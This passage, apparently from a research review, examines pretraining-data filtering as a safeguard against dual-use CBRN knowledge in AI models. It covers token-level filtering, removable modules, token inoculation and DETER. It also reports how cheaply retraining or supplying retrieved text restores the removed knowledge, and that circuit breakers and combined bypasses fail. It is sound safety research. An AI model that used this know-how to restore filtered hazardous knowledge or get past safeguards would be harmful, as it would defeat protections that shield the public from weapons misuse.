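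A text filter cannot check an image of a page unless someone transcribes it first, but a model that learns from images may learn to read the page directly.

A developer could test much of this with few resources and without handling dangerous material. It could degrade page images of proxy papers that a filter already catches so that they look like old microfiche, run them through OCR, and count how many the filter still catches. This would isolate the effect of bad scanning, though it would not reproduce old vocabulary.

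### What developers disclose

OpenAI was already filtering CBRN text before these experiments. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the subjects OpenAI removed from pretraining data with automated classifiers. OpenAI considered this an extra layer of protection and relied mainly on later stages of development, because filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context. The same card mentions that OpenAI gets non-public material, including archives, through partnerships.

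OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o for its open-weight models of August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but the card's account of the training data does not say how much. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This reduces how much biology a model sees overall but does not remove any particular fact.

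Other developers of open-weight models have published even less. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) refers to "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data and lists broad categories of harm, such as dangerous or malicious content. Some developers of biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, are more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of two such models excluded defined groups of viral data.

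Documents for newer models have not become more informative about filtering. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce potential risks. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one general sentence about filtering, and the only purpose it names is reducing personal information.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document required in the European Union, is more useful for understanding how archives enter training. It lists patent and other technical repositories, government resources and document-sharing services among the most relevant types of site OpenAI crawled. The training data also includes images that contain text. OpenAI reports "safety filtering" but does not mention CBRN. It also says it used keywords and classifiers to remove illegal content, which would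 not normally include a lawfully published technical report. The summary therefore shows that OpenAI trained a leading model on the kinds of sources that contain archival technical literature, but not whether it removed any dual-use material from them.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same parameters. Its section on training data names two filtering methods, "deduplication and classification", but does not explain what the classifiers look for. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Because the parameters are the same, training data cannot account for the difference between the two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a similar arrangement.

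O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how well the filtering worked. In an interview with Goldman (2025) in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, attributed this to competition and fear of copyright claims. She said the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

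Some secrecy about filtering is reasonable because the documents a good filter removes form a ready-made collection on the dangerous subject, much as a list of withdrawn records shows people where to look. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, even though they had targeted only proxy knowledge. But a developer could publish the share of documents it removed, the filter's error rates and the model's scores with and without filtering, without identifying any of the documents.

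### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the techniques developers use to make models safe are dual-use. A filter removes whatever its owner defines as harmful, which could be weapons information or criticism of a government. Among the methods they compare, filtering pretraining data requires the most computing power and expertise but changes a model most deeply. A user may get around a refusal by rewording a prompt, but no prompt can draw out a fact the model never learned unless the prompt supplies it. Ball and Hackemann note that keyword lists work well for removing particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints.

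Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where, according to press reports they cite, AI companies remove politically sensitive text from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers did not intend it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censors had shaped much of the available text in that language.

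Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue because unprotected models could help criminals and terrorists. They use the word "misuse" only for cases that violate human rights, including the right to access information, or that benefit a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training data and methods, and keeping enough competing models available that no single company or government decides what people can learn.

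Supporters of narrow filtering can reply that it removes technical detail but leaves the subject in place. The training data could still include the facts that a weapons programme existed, who ran it, whom it injured and why a treaty ended it. The original records would also stay in the archive for anyone to read, unlike the files that agencies took off the shelves of the National Archives. Censors already have keyword lists, so abandoning safety filters would not take away their means of censorship. The argument about open archives will weaken, however, as more people get their information from AI models instead of from the records.

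Trusted access could make filtering less of a problem for legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could train it on filtered data, then connect it to a restricted library when a trusted user needs the missing information. This would help a researcher at a recognized laboratory. An independent historian or journalist might have more trouble qualifying, and someone would still have to decide who counts as trusted.

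The filters tested so far are too broad to fully support the reply. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, EleutherAI says it expects better filters to achieve more while removing far less. But it concludes from the benchmark scores that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. Those benchmarks test broad school subjects, reading and common sense, so a filter could remove every record of one nuclear accident, or of the veterans it harmed, without changing the scores.

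An audit like the one at the National Archives could reveal such losses. A developer could publish its definition of hazardous text and let independent reviewers read a random sample of what its filter removed. The reviewers could count how many of those documents contained technical detail and how many were about history, politics or other subjects.

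## Experiments on finer removal and on whether it lasts

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiment keep or delete whole documents. If a single page of the 1954 corrosion report were dangerous, such a filter would either delete the other seventy-nine pages with it or keep all eighty. Researchers have since tried removing less text, confining knowledge of a subject to one part of the model, and teaching a model when to withhold what it has learned. They have also measured how much further training it takes to undo a removal.

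### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford label every token in the training data and filter out only the unwanted ones. Their reasoning draws partly on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English pages, which learned basic French from quotations in a few of them. A short passage can therefore teach a model something even when the rest of the document is about another subject.

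Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. They first labelled each token in a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. About 600 features responded to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This extra step captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", including words like "insert" that are not medical on their own.

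The researchers then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens to label the full corpus with little compute. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words before and after "virus" show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

A developer can then either mask the flagged tokens or replace them. With masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context for later words but does not learn to predict it. This keeps sentences readable, though the model may still learn something from seeing medical words in use. Replacing each flagged token with a marker meaning "hidden" prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

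Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They scored slightly lower than an unfiltered model on biology and showed no noticeable drop in other subjects. These models' answers to everyday health questions scored at least ten times lower for correctness. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

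### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report that replacing tokens caused an effective compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times in medicine, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. They measured how badly the filtered model predicts the next token in medical papers (its loss) and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 times means the unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model.

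A rough calculation converts this into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computing grows with the square of the number of parameters:

- Replacing tokens: √7,000 ≈ 84, and 1.8 billion ÷ 84 ≈ 21 million parameters.
- Filtering documents: √30 ≈ 5.5, and 1.8 billion ÷ 5.5 ≈ 330 million parameters.

In medicine, then, the token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered model of about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model Rathi and Radford trained, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating a trend line. The exact number deserves little weight, but the gap between the two methods is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimate were far off.

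The figure also does not mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much effort. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, undoing token replacement took about 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning, so by this measure token replacement was roughly nine times as durable as document filtering.

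All of this depends on good labels. The best classifier still disagreed with the sample labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added wrong labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold can compensate by catching more of the medical text, but it also removes more harmless text and lowers performance in all areas.

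### Modules that a developer can delete

Another approach lets the model learn a dual-use subject but stores most of that knowledge in a part that the developer can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which was developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

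GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of a language model for each dual-use subject, and the groups for one subject form its module. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its shared parameters and the virology module. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters, so knowledge specific to virology tends to collect in the module. When the model trains on general text, a random module is sometimes active too, which teaches the model to perform well with or without the modules.

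Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that one training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model, since each module can be kept or deleted. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. Filtering documents instead would require a separate training run for every version.

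The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for specialized code. Some of the nuclear physics text came from OSTI, the Energy Department office that also holds the scanned reports. This may be the closest any of these experiments came to archival technical literature, although OSTI also holds many modern papers. Deleting a subject's module removed about as much ability in that subject as leaving it out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

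Roland and colleagues measured removal by comparing each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Their compute ratio is the fraction of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing is missing. In an early test on children's stories, the ratio for one omitted topic was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM. Neither ratio is near zero, probably because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

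GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless. The average ratio for subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. This is probably because labelled virology text first makes the virology module specialize, and unlabelled virology text then mostly changes that module instead of the shared parameters.

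An earlier method produced a similar result. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories slipped through, but their method's effect declined more slowly. They also used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which made training on other subjects about 6 percent less efficient.

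Archives would be a harder test because a filter would miss the same outdated terms every time instead of missing text at random. If the missed text resembled the labelled text closely enough, the right module might still absorb it. In a blog post about GRAM, Roland and colleagues name non-random errors as a question for future research.

A simpler alternative to GRAM, called LoRA, is to train a model on filtered data and then add a small set of parameters for each sensitive subject. LoRA matched GRAM in the main experiment but did worse when several of the additions were active together. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

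### Keeping the knowledge but withholding it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun of the Korean company NAVER take the opposite view. They argue that a model needs knowledge of hazardous material to refuse precisely, because a model trained only to refuse tends to reject harmless questions on related subjects too. Their method, token inoculation (July 2026), further trains a finished model on text with a special token before each hazardous sentence. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model never supplies the token to the public, so users get the refusal.

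For one of the study's largest models, which have 14 billion parameters, accuracy on proxy questions about hazardous biology fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average score on general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Ordinary refusal training reduced accuracy on the proxy questions further, to 1.9 percent, but cut the average score on the other subjects to 47.9 percent.

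The researchers also removed the answer choices and had the model write its own replies. With token inoculation, it refused 88 percent of the hazardous questions and 30 percent of ordinary virology questions. With ordinary refusal training, it refused 48 percent of the virology questions, so token inoculation reduced unnecessary refusals but did not eliminate them. A model trained with an unlearning method almost never refused and usually answered incorrectly, but a reply can get the main point wrong and still include correct details. AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 percent of that model's replies, compared with 6.9 percent for token inoculation.

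These results concern refusing some questions in a subject while answering others, so they don't necessarily conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions as well as or better than an unfiltered model. A model not trained on medical text can learn to refuse the whole subject because all of it is unfamiliar. But Rathi and Radford found that such a model was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, which it would need to do to answer some medical questions and refuse others. For the corrosion report, the difference is between refusing every question about copper alloys and refusing only those about the one dangerous page.

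Token inoculation by itself protects only a model that stays on its owner's computers, not an open-weight release, because Lee, Han and Yun's analysis excludes anyone who has the model's parameters. They chose which sentences to mark by comparing them with two keyword lists, so the method could also miss sentences that use outdated terms.

### How much retraining restores the knowledge

For open-weight models, tamper resistance matters as much as the initial removal. In *DETER*, published in November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi again used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them.

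They then retrained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it took to match an unfiltered model's loss. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 times |
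| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage of DETER grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The delays were small in absolute terms. At about three-quarters of a word per token, document filtering delayed recovery by the equivalent of one short book, and DETER by about twenty. DETER's delay of 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the text the largest model had trained on. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering disappeared with further retraining.

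DETER barely changed general performance but hurt performance on biology more than document filtering did. Classifier mistakes also do more harm under DETER. If a filter wrongly flags the corrosion report, the model does not learn from it. DETER might also make the model worse at predicting similar text.

Estimates of how long filtering lasts vary greatly between studies. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, undoing the filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not fully caught up after about 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed about 0.1 million. The studies filtered different text and measured recovery differently, so a durability figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers just by adjusting to their style, but it needs particular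 facts to answer exam questions.

### Retraining filtered protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026 by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, gives the cost in dollars. Protein language models, which researchers use in biotechnology, learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading chatbots. Before this paper, nobody had measured how long the effect of leaving out viral data lasts in these models.

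The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed. The removed sets ranged from the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. The researchers then tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and identify which distant parts of a protein touch.

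Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected their ability to fill in other proteins. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved at predicting mutations in viral proteins only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models did (plausible range 13 to 60 percent). For other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much.

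Retraining restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, retraining cost between $47 and $79 in computing in the most expensive case. Under the same assumptions, retraining a model with 650 million parameters cost about $15. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the trend is too irregular to say at what size. The computing needed rose by a factor of 9 to 16 from the 150-million-parameter model to the 650-million one, but only by a factor of 3 to 6 from there to the 3-billion one. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

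They also estimate that a retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 today if a suitable dataset already existed. The protein figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing data because most relevant sequences are already in public databases. Anyone trying to restore knowledge from old technical reports, however, would first have to find the right ones and turn them into usable text. This practical obscurity gives a filtered model some extra protection, which better OCR and search will reduce.

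Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling access to data is more realistic for new biological measurements than for a report that a library scanned years ago.

### How removal changes with model size

In three of these studies, the effect of removal, relative to an unfiltered model, grew with model size. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which doesn't require that subject's documents. A larger model has already learned the general patterns and improves mainly by picking up specialized facts, so it loses more when the documents are missing.

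The comparison with an unfiltered model can mislead, though. Roland and colleagues found that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A filtered model may fall further behind an otherwise identical unfiltered model and still know more about those subjects than last year's unfiltered model. A model's absolute ability matters most for public safety because it determines how much the model can help a user.

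The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which a sufficiently capable model learns a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents a search tool supplies.

Results differ on whether larger models need more or less training, relative to pretraining, to restore removed knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering hardly changed with model size, while the amount used for pretraining grew about ninefold. As a share of pretraining, the text needed fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 percent. With DETER, the share fell less, from about 0.017 to 0.010 percent. In the protein study, the share rose with model size, perhaps partly because those models all trained on the same amount of data.

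### What carries over to frontier models and old reports

The table compares the methods. The durability results come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods against each other.

| Method | What it removes | Largest model tested | Cost to useful knowledge | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level filtering | Single tokens | 1.8 billion parameters | Slight loss in biology | About 13 times as much retraining as unlearning |
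| GRAM | A module for one subject | 5 billion | Little change in general performance | Similar to document filtering against a small amount of retraining |
| Token inoculation | Nothing; the model withholds answers | 14 billion | About 7 percent of the average exam score, plus refusals of ordinary virology questions | Not tested against someone who has the parameters |
| DETER | Documents, with active suppression | 1.03 billion | Little general loss, more in biology | About 20 times as much retraining as document filtering |
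| Protein data filtering | Viral sequences | 3 billion | Very little for other proteins | Under $80 to reverse |

The finding most likely to generalize is that a model learns less about a subject when most of the relevant text is missing. It holds for language and proteins, for several subjects, and for models of very different sizes. The exact figures are much less likely to generalize, because leading models are far larger than any of these and their developers train them extensively after pretraining to follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. They also trained only one model at each size from 2 billion parameters upwards and measured only how well the models predict text, which may not match how well they perform practical tasks.

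Medicine is also an easier test case than weapons knowledge. It is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and Glarou and Jaggi could remove a fifth of their corpus to suppress it. No developer would give up that much text to remove one kind of weapons knowledge. The hazardous material would be a tiny share of the corpus, so removing it would mean losing less text, but it would be harder to find and would look more like the ordinary chemistry or physics around it. Rathi and Radford add that a classifier finds text about a subject, which is not always the text that teaches the skill.

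Token filtering could hide a few lines of the corrosion report and keep the rest, including the history that a document filter would throw away. But it needs a label for every token, and some tokens carry no meaning alone. A temperature of 250 degrees could come from a recipe or from a sensitive procedure. The neighbouring words usually make the difference clear in clean prose, but a number in a badly transcribed table may have lost its column heading, leaving the classifier with little context for labelling it.

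None of the studies reports a separate test on OCR text or historical vocabulary. A team could run one on a harmless subject such as corrosion by checking whether a filter or a GRAM module removes knowledge from the oldest scanned reports as well as the newest.

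## Experiments in which the model is given the missing text

A model that never trained on a report can still read it if a user or a search tool supplies the text. This limit of filtering training data matters most for rare documents, which models seldom learn from training but can read once someone finds a copy.

### Answering from memory and from a supplied text

To measure this limit, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers containing proxy knowledge. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer easily with the abstract. They gave each model the test in two forms. The closed-book form contained only the questions, and the open-book form also included the abstract for each question.

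The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. This comparison comes from the researchers' written account, as their bar chart of the accuracies has no printed values.

The filter had removed only documents about one group of subjects, so the models could still read English and knew some general biology. That was enough to find an answer in a paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine the supplied text with what it already knows.

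This was an easy reading test. The model was given a short, clean, modern abstract that contained the answer and nothing misleading, as if a search tool had returned exactly the right passage. The test shows that a filtered model can pick out a stated fact, but not that it could follow an eighty-page report, notice that two tables are inconsistent, or supply a step the author left out because every colleague knew it. Missing background knowledge might matter more in those tasks, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could be wider.

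O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it is given text on a chosen subject. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the abstract, a case in which filtering does not protect. But the safeguard wore off quickly when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same retraining left the filtered models' scores unchanged. None of the safeguards held when the researchers combined different ways of getting around them.

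### How often a fact must appear in training

By 2023, researchers had found that whether a model knows a fact depends on how often that fact appeared in its training data, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Later work confirmed this and began to quantify it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this pattern holds across languages and appears early in training.

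*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports the most controlled recent experiment. Lu and Zhang wrote short biographies of 20,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. They scattered the biographies through ordinary web text, repeating some up to 256 times and including others only once, and trained small models on the resulting one billion tokens. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 percent at about 10 appearances to 80 percent at about 100.

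Those models had only about 42 million parameters, and larger ones probably need fewer repetitions. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model of about one billion parameters on questions about real people and things. The model learned about 8 percent of the facts that appeared one to ten times, by a generous standard that required only one correct answer linking the subject to the fact. Models therefore sometimes learn rare facts, and nobody can assume that a model has missed a particular one.

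*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) measured how much training data was needed to keep a model's knowledge of a text at a target level. During the training of another model of about one billion parameters, software repeatedly tested its knowledge of four fictional texts and added more or fewer paraphrases of them as needed. Each text required about 0.003 percent of the training data, or 30 tokens per million. By comparison, the 1954 corrosion report might contain 50,000 tokens, which in a corpus of one trillion tokens is 0.05 per million, or 1/600 of that share. The comparison is rough, because the experiment maintained the knowledge throughout training, and a model might need much less data to have it only at the end. The share may also differ for larger models and longer texts.

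Repetition matters partly because models forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one fact and then on ten others. The model could still use the first fact in fewer than one test in ten when the later facts came as repeated statements, and in nearly half when they came as varied examples. How the researchers had taught the first fact made little difference.

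In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had once learned, but the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69 percent of its original increase in likelihood. A model that fails such questions may therefore still retain part of the answer, which is one reason to test filtered models by retraining them as well as by questioning them.

Training methods that use less computing may make rare facts harder to learn. Lu and Zhang compared a standard number format with a 4-bit one, which saves computing by storing numbers less precisely. On web text, the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many appearances of a fact to learn it. Its overall prediction error was only about 2 percent higher, so a developer who tracked only that error would hardly notice the difference.

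### What rarity means for filtering

The corrosion report contains both common and rare facts. Thousands of documents mention that seawater can pit copper alloys, but the weight that one sample lost in one year may appear on one page of one report. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their corpora, so two scans of the same report may count as one. If later papers repeat the measurement in their own words, those papers stay in the corpus and the model is trained on the measurement more often.

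The research on rare facts complicates O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering suits precise scientific facts because few documents contain them. If a measurement appears in only three reports, the model probably would not learn it even if all three stayed in the training data. Filtering should make the most difference for facts that appear often enough to learn but in few enough documents to remove. Facts from an active research literature fit that description better than facts from a single forgotten report.

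Rarity also affects attempts to restore the knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rare facts stay hard to learn even after substantial retraining. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on new documents learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned people and places, and there were some facts that no model learned. In a longer run of 100 passes over the same documents, a small model kept getting better at predicting the text, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Durability figures based on how well a model predicts text, such as those of Glarou and Jaggi, may therefore understate how much retraining rare facts require.

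A search tool needs only one copy of the measurement, as long as its index leads to the right page. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists retrieval among the standard remedies for rare knowledge and notes that models often make up answers to questions about rare facts. A model asked to recall the sample's weight loss might give a plausible but invented number, while a retrieved page would give the real one and a way to check it.

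### Agents that find and read scans

An AI agent can search the web, open a file, look at the page image and search again if it has the wrong page. If a library's 2008 transcription of the corrosion report garbled every table, an agent that found the report by its title could still read the tables from the scan.

The closest test of giving a model the missing text uses a scanned steel catalogue. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (Xu, 2026) used 83 scanned pages of product tables from the catalogue and about 450 pages of bridge drawings. The drawings were digital files with accurate text, so only the catalogue resembles an old archive. Many of its tables were sideways on the page, and OCR had turned them into nonsense.

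Xu built a simple index for each collection. The catalogue index used only the contents page, which lists product categories and page numbers. The drawings index used titles, groupings worked out from the drawing numbers, and the text on the pages. A keyword search picked three pages, and the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the question from their images. The comparison systems searched OCR text for the catalogue and AI-written page descriptions for the drawings.

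| Result (%) | Scanned steel catalogue | Digital bridge drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Right page among the first three, comparison system | 23.1 | 30.7 |
| Right page among the first three, Xu's index | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| Correct answer, comparison system | 16.1 | 24.3 |
| Correct answer, Xu's index | 30.6 | 65.6 |
| Correct answer when given the right page | 83.3 | 93.0 |

The model had much more trouble finding the right page than reading it. Given the right page, it correctly answered five out of six questions about the scanned catalogue, even though the OCR text of the same tables was useless. It correctly answered 91.7 percent of the questions about dimensions on the bridge drawings. That is better than the general evidence on machine reading of drawings would suggest, but these were clean digital drawings and the answers were printed on them.

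Adding bad OCR text to the contents-page index cut the search's success rate for the catalogue from 65.6 to 24.7 percent. This was partly because the contents page names every category and so crowded out the pages it pointed to. In one category where the OCR was good, the OCR text led to 13 of the 15 target pages, while the contents page led to none.

The catalogue results also show a limit on the system's reading. If finding pages and reading them were independent, Xu's system should have answered about 0.656 × 0.833 = 55 percent of the questions correctly, but it answered only 30.6 percent correctly. Xu attributes the shortfall to poor scans and to product tables that ran over more pages than the system retrieved. Long tables of measurements in old reports would cause the same problem, although an agent that can turn to the next page should do better than a system that always retrieves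 three pages.

These figures probably overstate the model's ability. Gemini wrote the questions by looking at the pages and then answered them, so the test may leave out details Gemini could not see. Most of the bridge questions also included a drawing number or similar clue, which an engineer on the project would have but an outsider would not. An outsider searching an unfamiliar archive is like a patent searcher in the past who did not have the patent's number. The test collection also had only 83 pages, while a national archive has millions.

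Other experiments confirm that text helps even when a model already has the page images. *Found but Not Read* (2026) gave six vision-language models 16 page images from the right part of a document, then added the passages from those pages that best matched the question. Accuracy rose for every model on both kinds of question, so the models had been missing evidence that was in the images. Those documents were digital originals. The extra text from a bad scan would contain errors, but an agent can make a new transcription for a fraction of a cent per page.

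Better OCR also improves the search itself. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) reports gains of more than ten percentage points from changing the OCR while keeping the search method the same. For questions about figures, searching the page images directly still worked much better than searching text. A search needs only one copy of a fact to find it, but the pages around it help a model use it. In a test on 3,230 pages of scientific papers, Jones and Pierse (2026, *IRPAPERS*) found that five retrieved pages led to better answers than the single correct page.

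An archive whose scans are online but poorly transcribed is therefore less obscure than searching it would suggest. Thin catalogue entries and missing indexes provide most of its remaining protection, and anyone who downloads the scans and transcribes them again can remove much of it. A report that exists only on film remains protected, because an agent cannot read a page that nobody has scanned.

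### Whether retrieval defeats filtering

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models, because a user can retrain the model or give it the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues call for methods that survive retraining and stop a model from both remembering a dangerous subject and reasoning about it. No such method yet exists for open-weight models.

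A stronger version of the objection is that filtering is pointless whether or not a developer can stop a model from using dangerous text that someone supplies. If the developer can, the same safeguard should also cover what the model remembers. If the developer cannot, the user will supply the text that was filtered out.

This argument assumes that the user has the text or can easily get it, which is often untrue. Someone may not know that a useful report exists, or which of its details matter. A model that had learned those details could provide them without being asked, but a model trained on filtered data would have to work out what to search for and then find it. This protection weakens as archives improve their search tools.

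Retraining has a similar cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a genuinely hazardous collection might need scarcer expertise. They expect good data, rather than computing, to become the main obstacle. But someone who wants one question answered does not need a whole training set, so this expense hinders retraining much more than retrieval.

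O'Brien and colleagues also argued in 2025 that a model adds little when the text is easy to search for, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is convincing when the answer is one sentence in an abstract, but less so for a current agent, which can open hundreds of scans, read several languages and compare what it finds while the user does something else. That help comes from the agent's general skill at searching and reading, which filtering is meant to leave intact.

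A company hosting a model can combine filtering with checks on each question, retrieved page and answer. If someone gets past those checks but doesn't supply the missing text, a filtered model can reveal less. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford call filtering the safer option while robust safeguards after pretraining are lacking. They suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. Connecting the filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users would avoid the need for a second model.

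Filtering is therefore worth having as one layer of protection. It is weakest when someone already has the document and runs an open-weight model privately, because no company can check what they give the model.

### Which route each control affects

| Control | What the model remembers | What the model can read | On a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Removes much of the chosen subject | Little effect | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
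| Circuit breaking | Suppresses it | Suppresses its use | Retraining undoes it quickly |
| Checks on a hosted model's questions, sources and answers | Can block answers | Can block pages and answers | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Restricted library for trusted users | No effect | Decides who gets the text | Works only if no other copy is available |
| An archive's limits on access | Affects only later training | Blocks reading until another copy turns up | Same as for a hosted model |

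The best control depends on how common the information is. When hundreds of papers repeat the same knowledge, a single archive can do little to restrict it, and filtering has the most material to remove. The model has probably not learned a measurement that appears in only one old report, and the decisions that matter then are whether to scan the report, how well to index it and whether to offer it for bulk download.

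## Human studies of what written information can achieve

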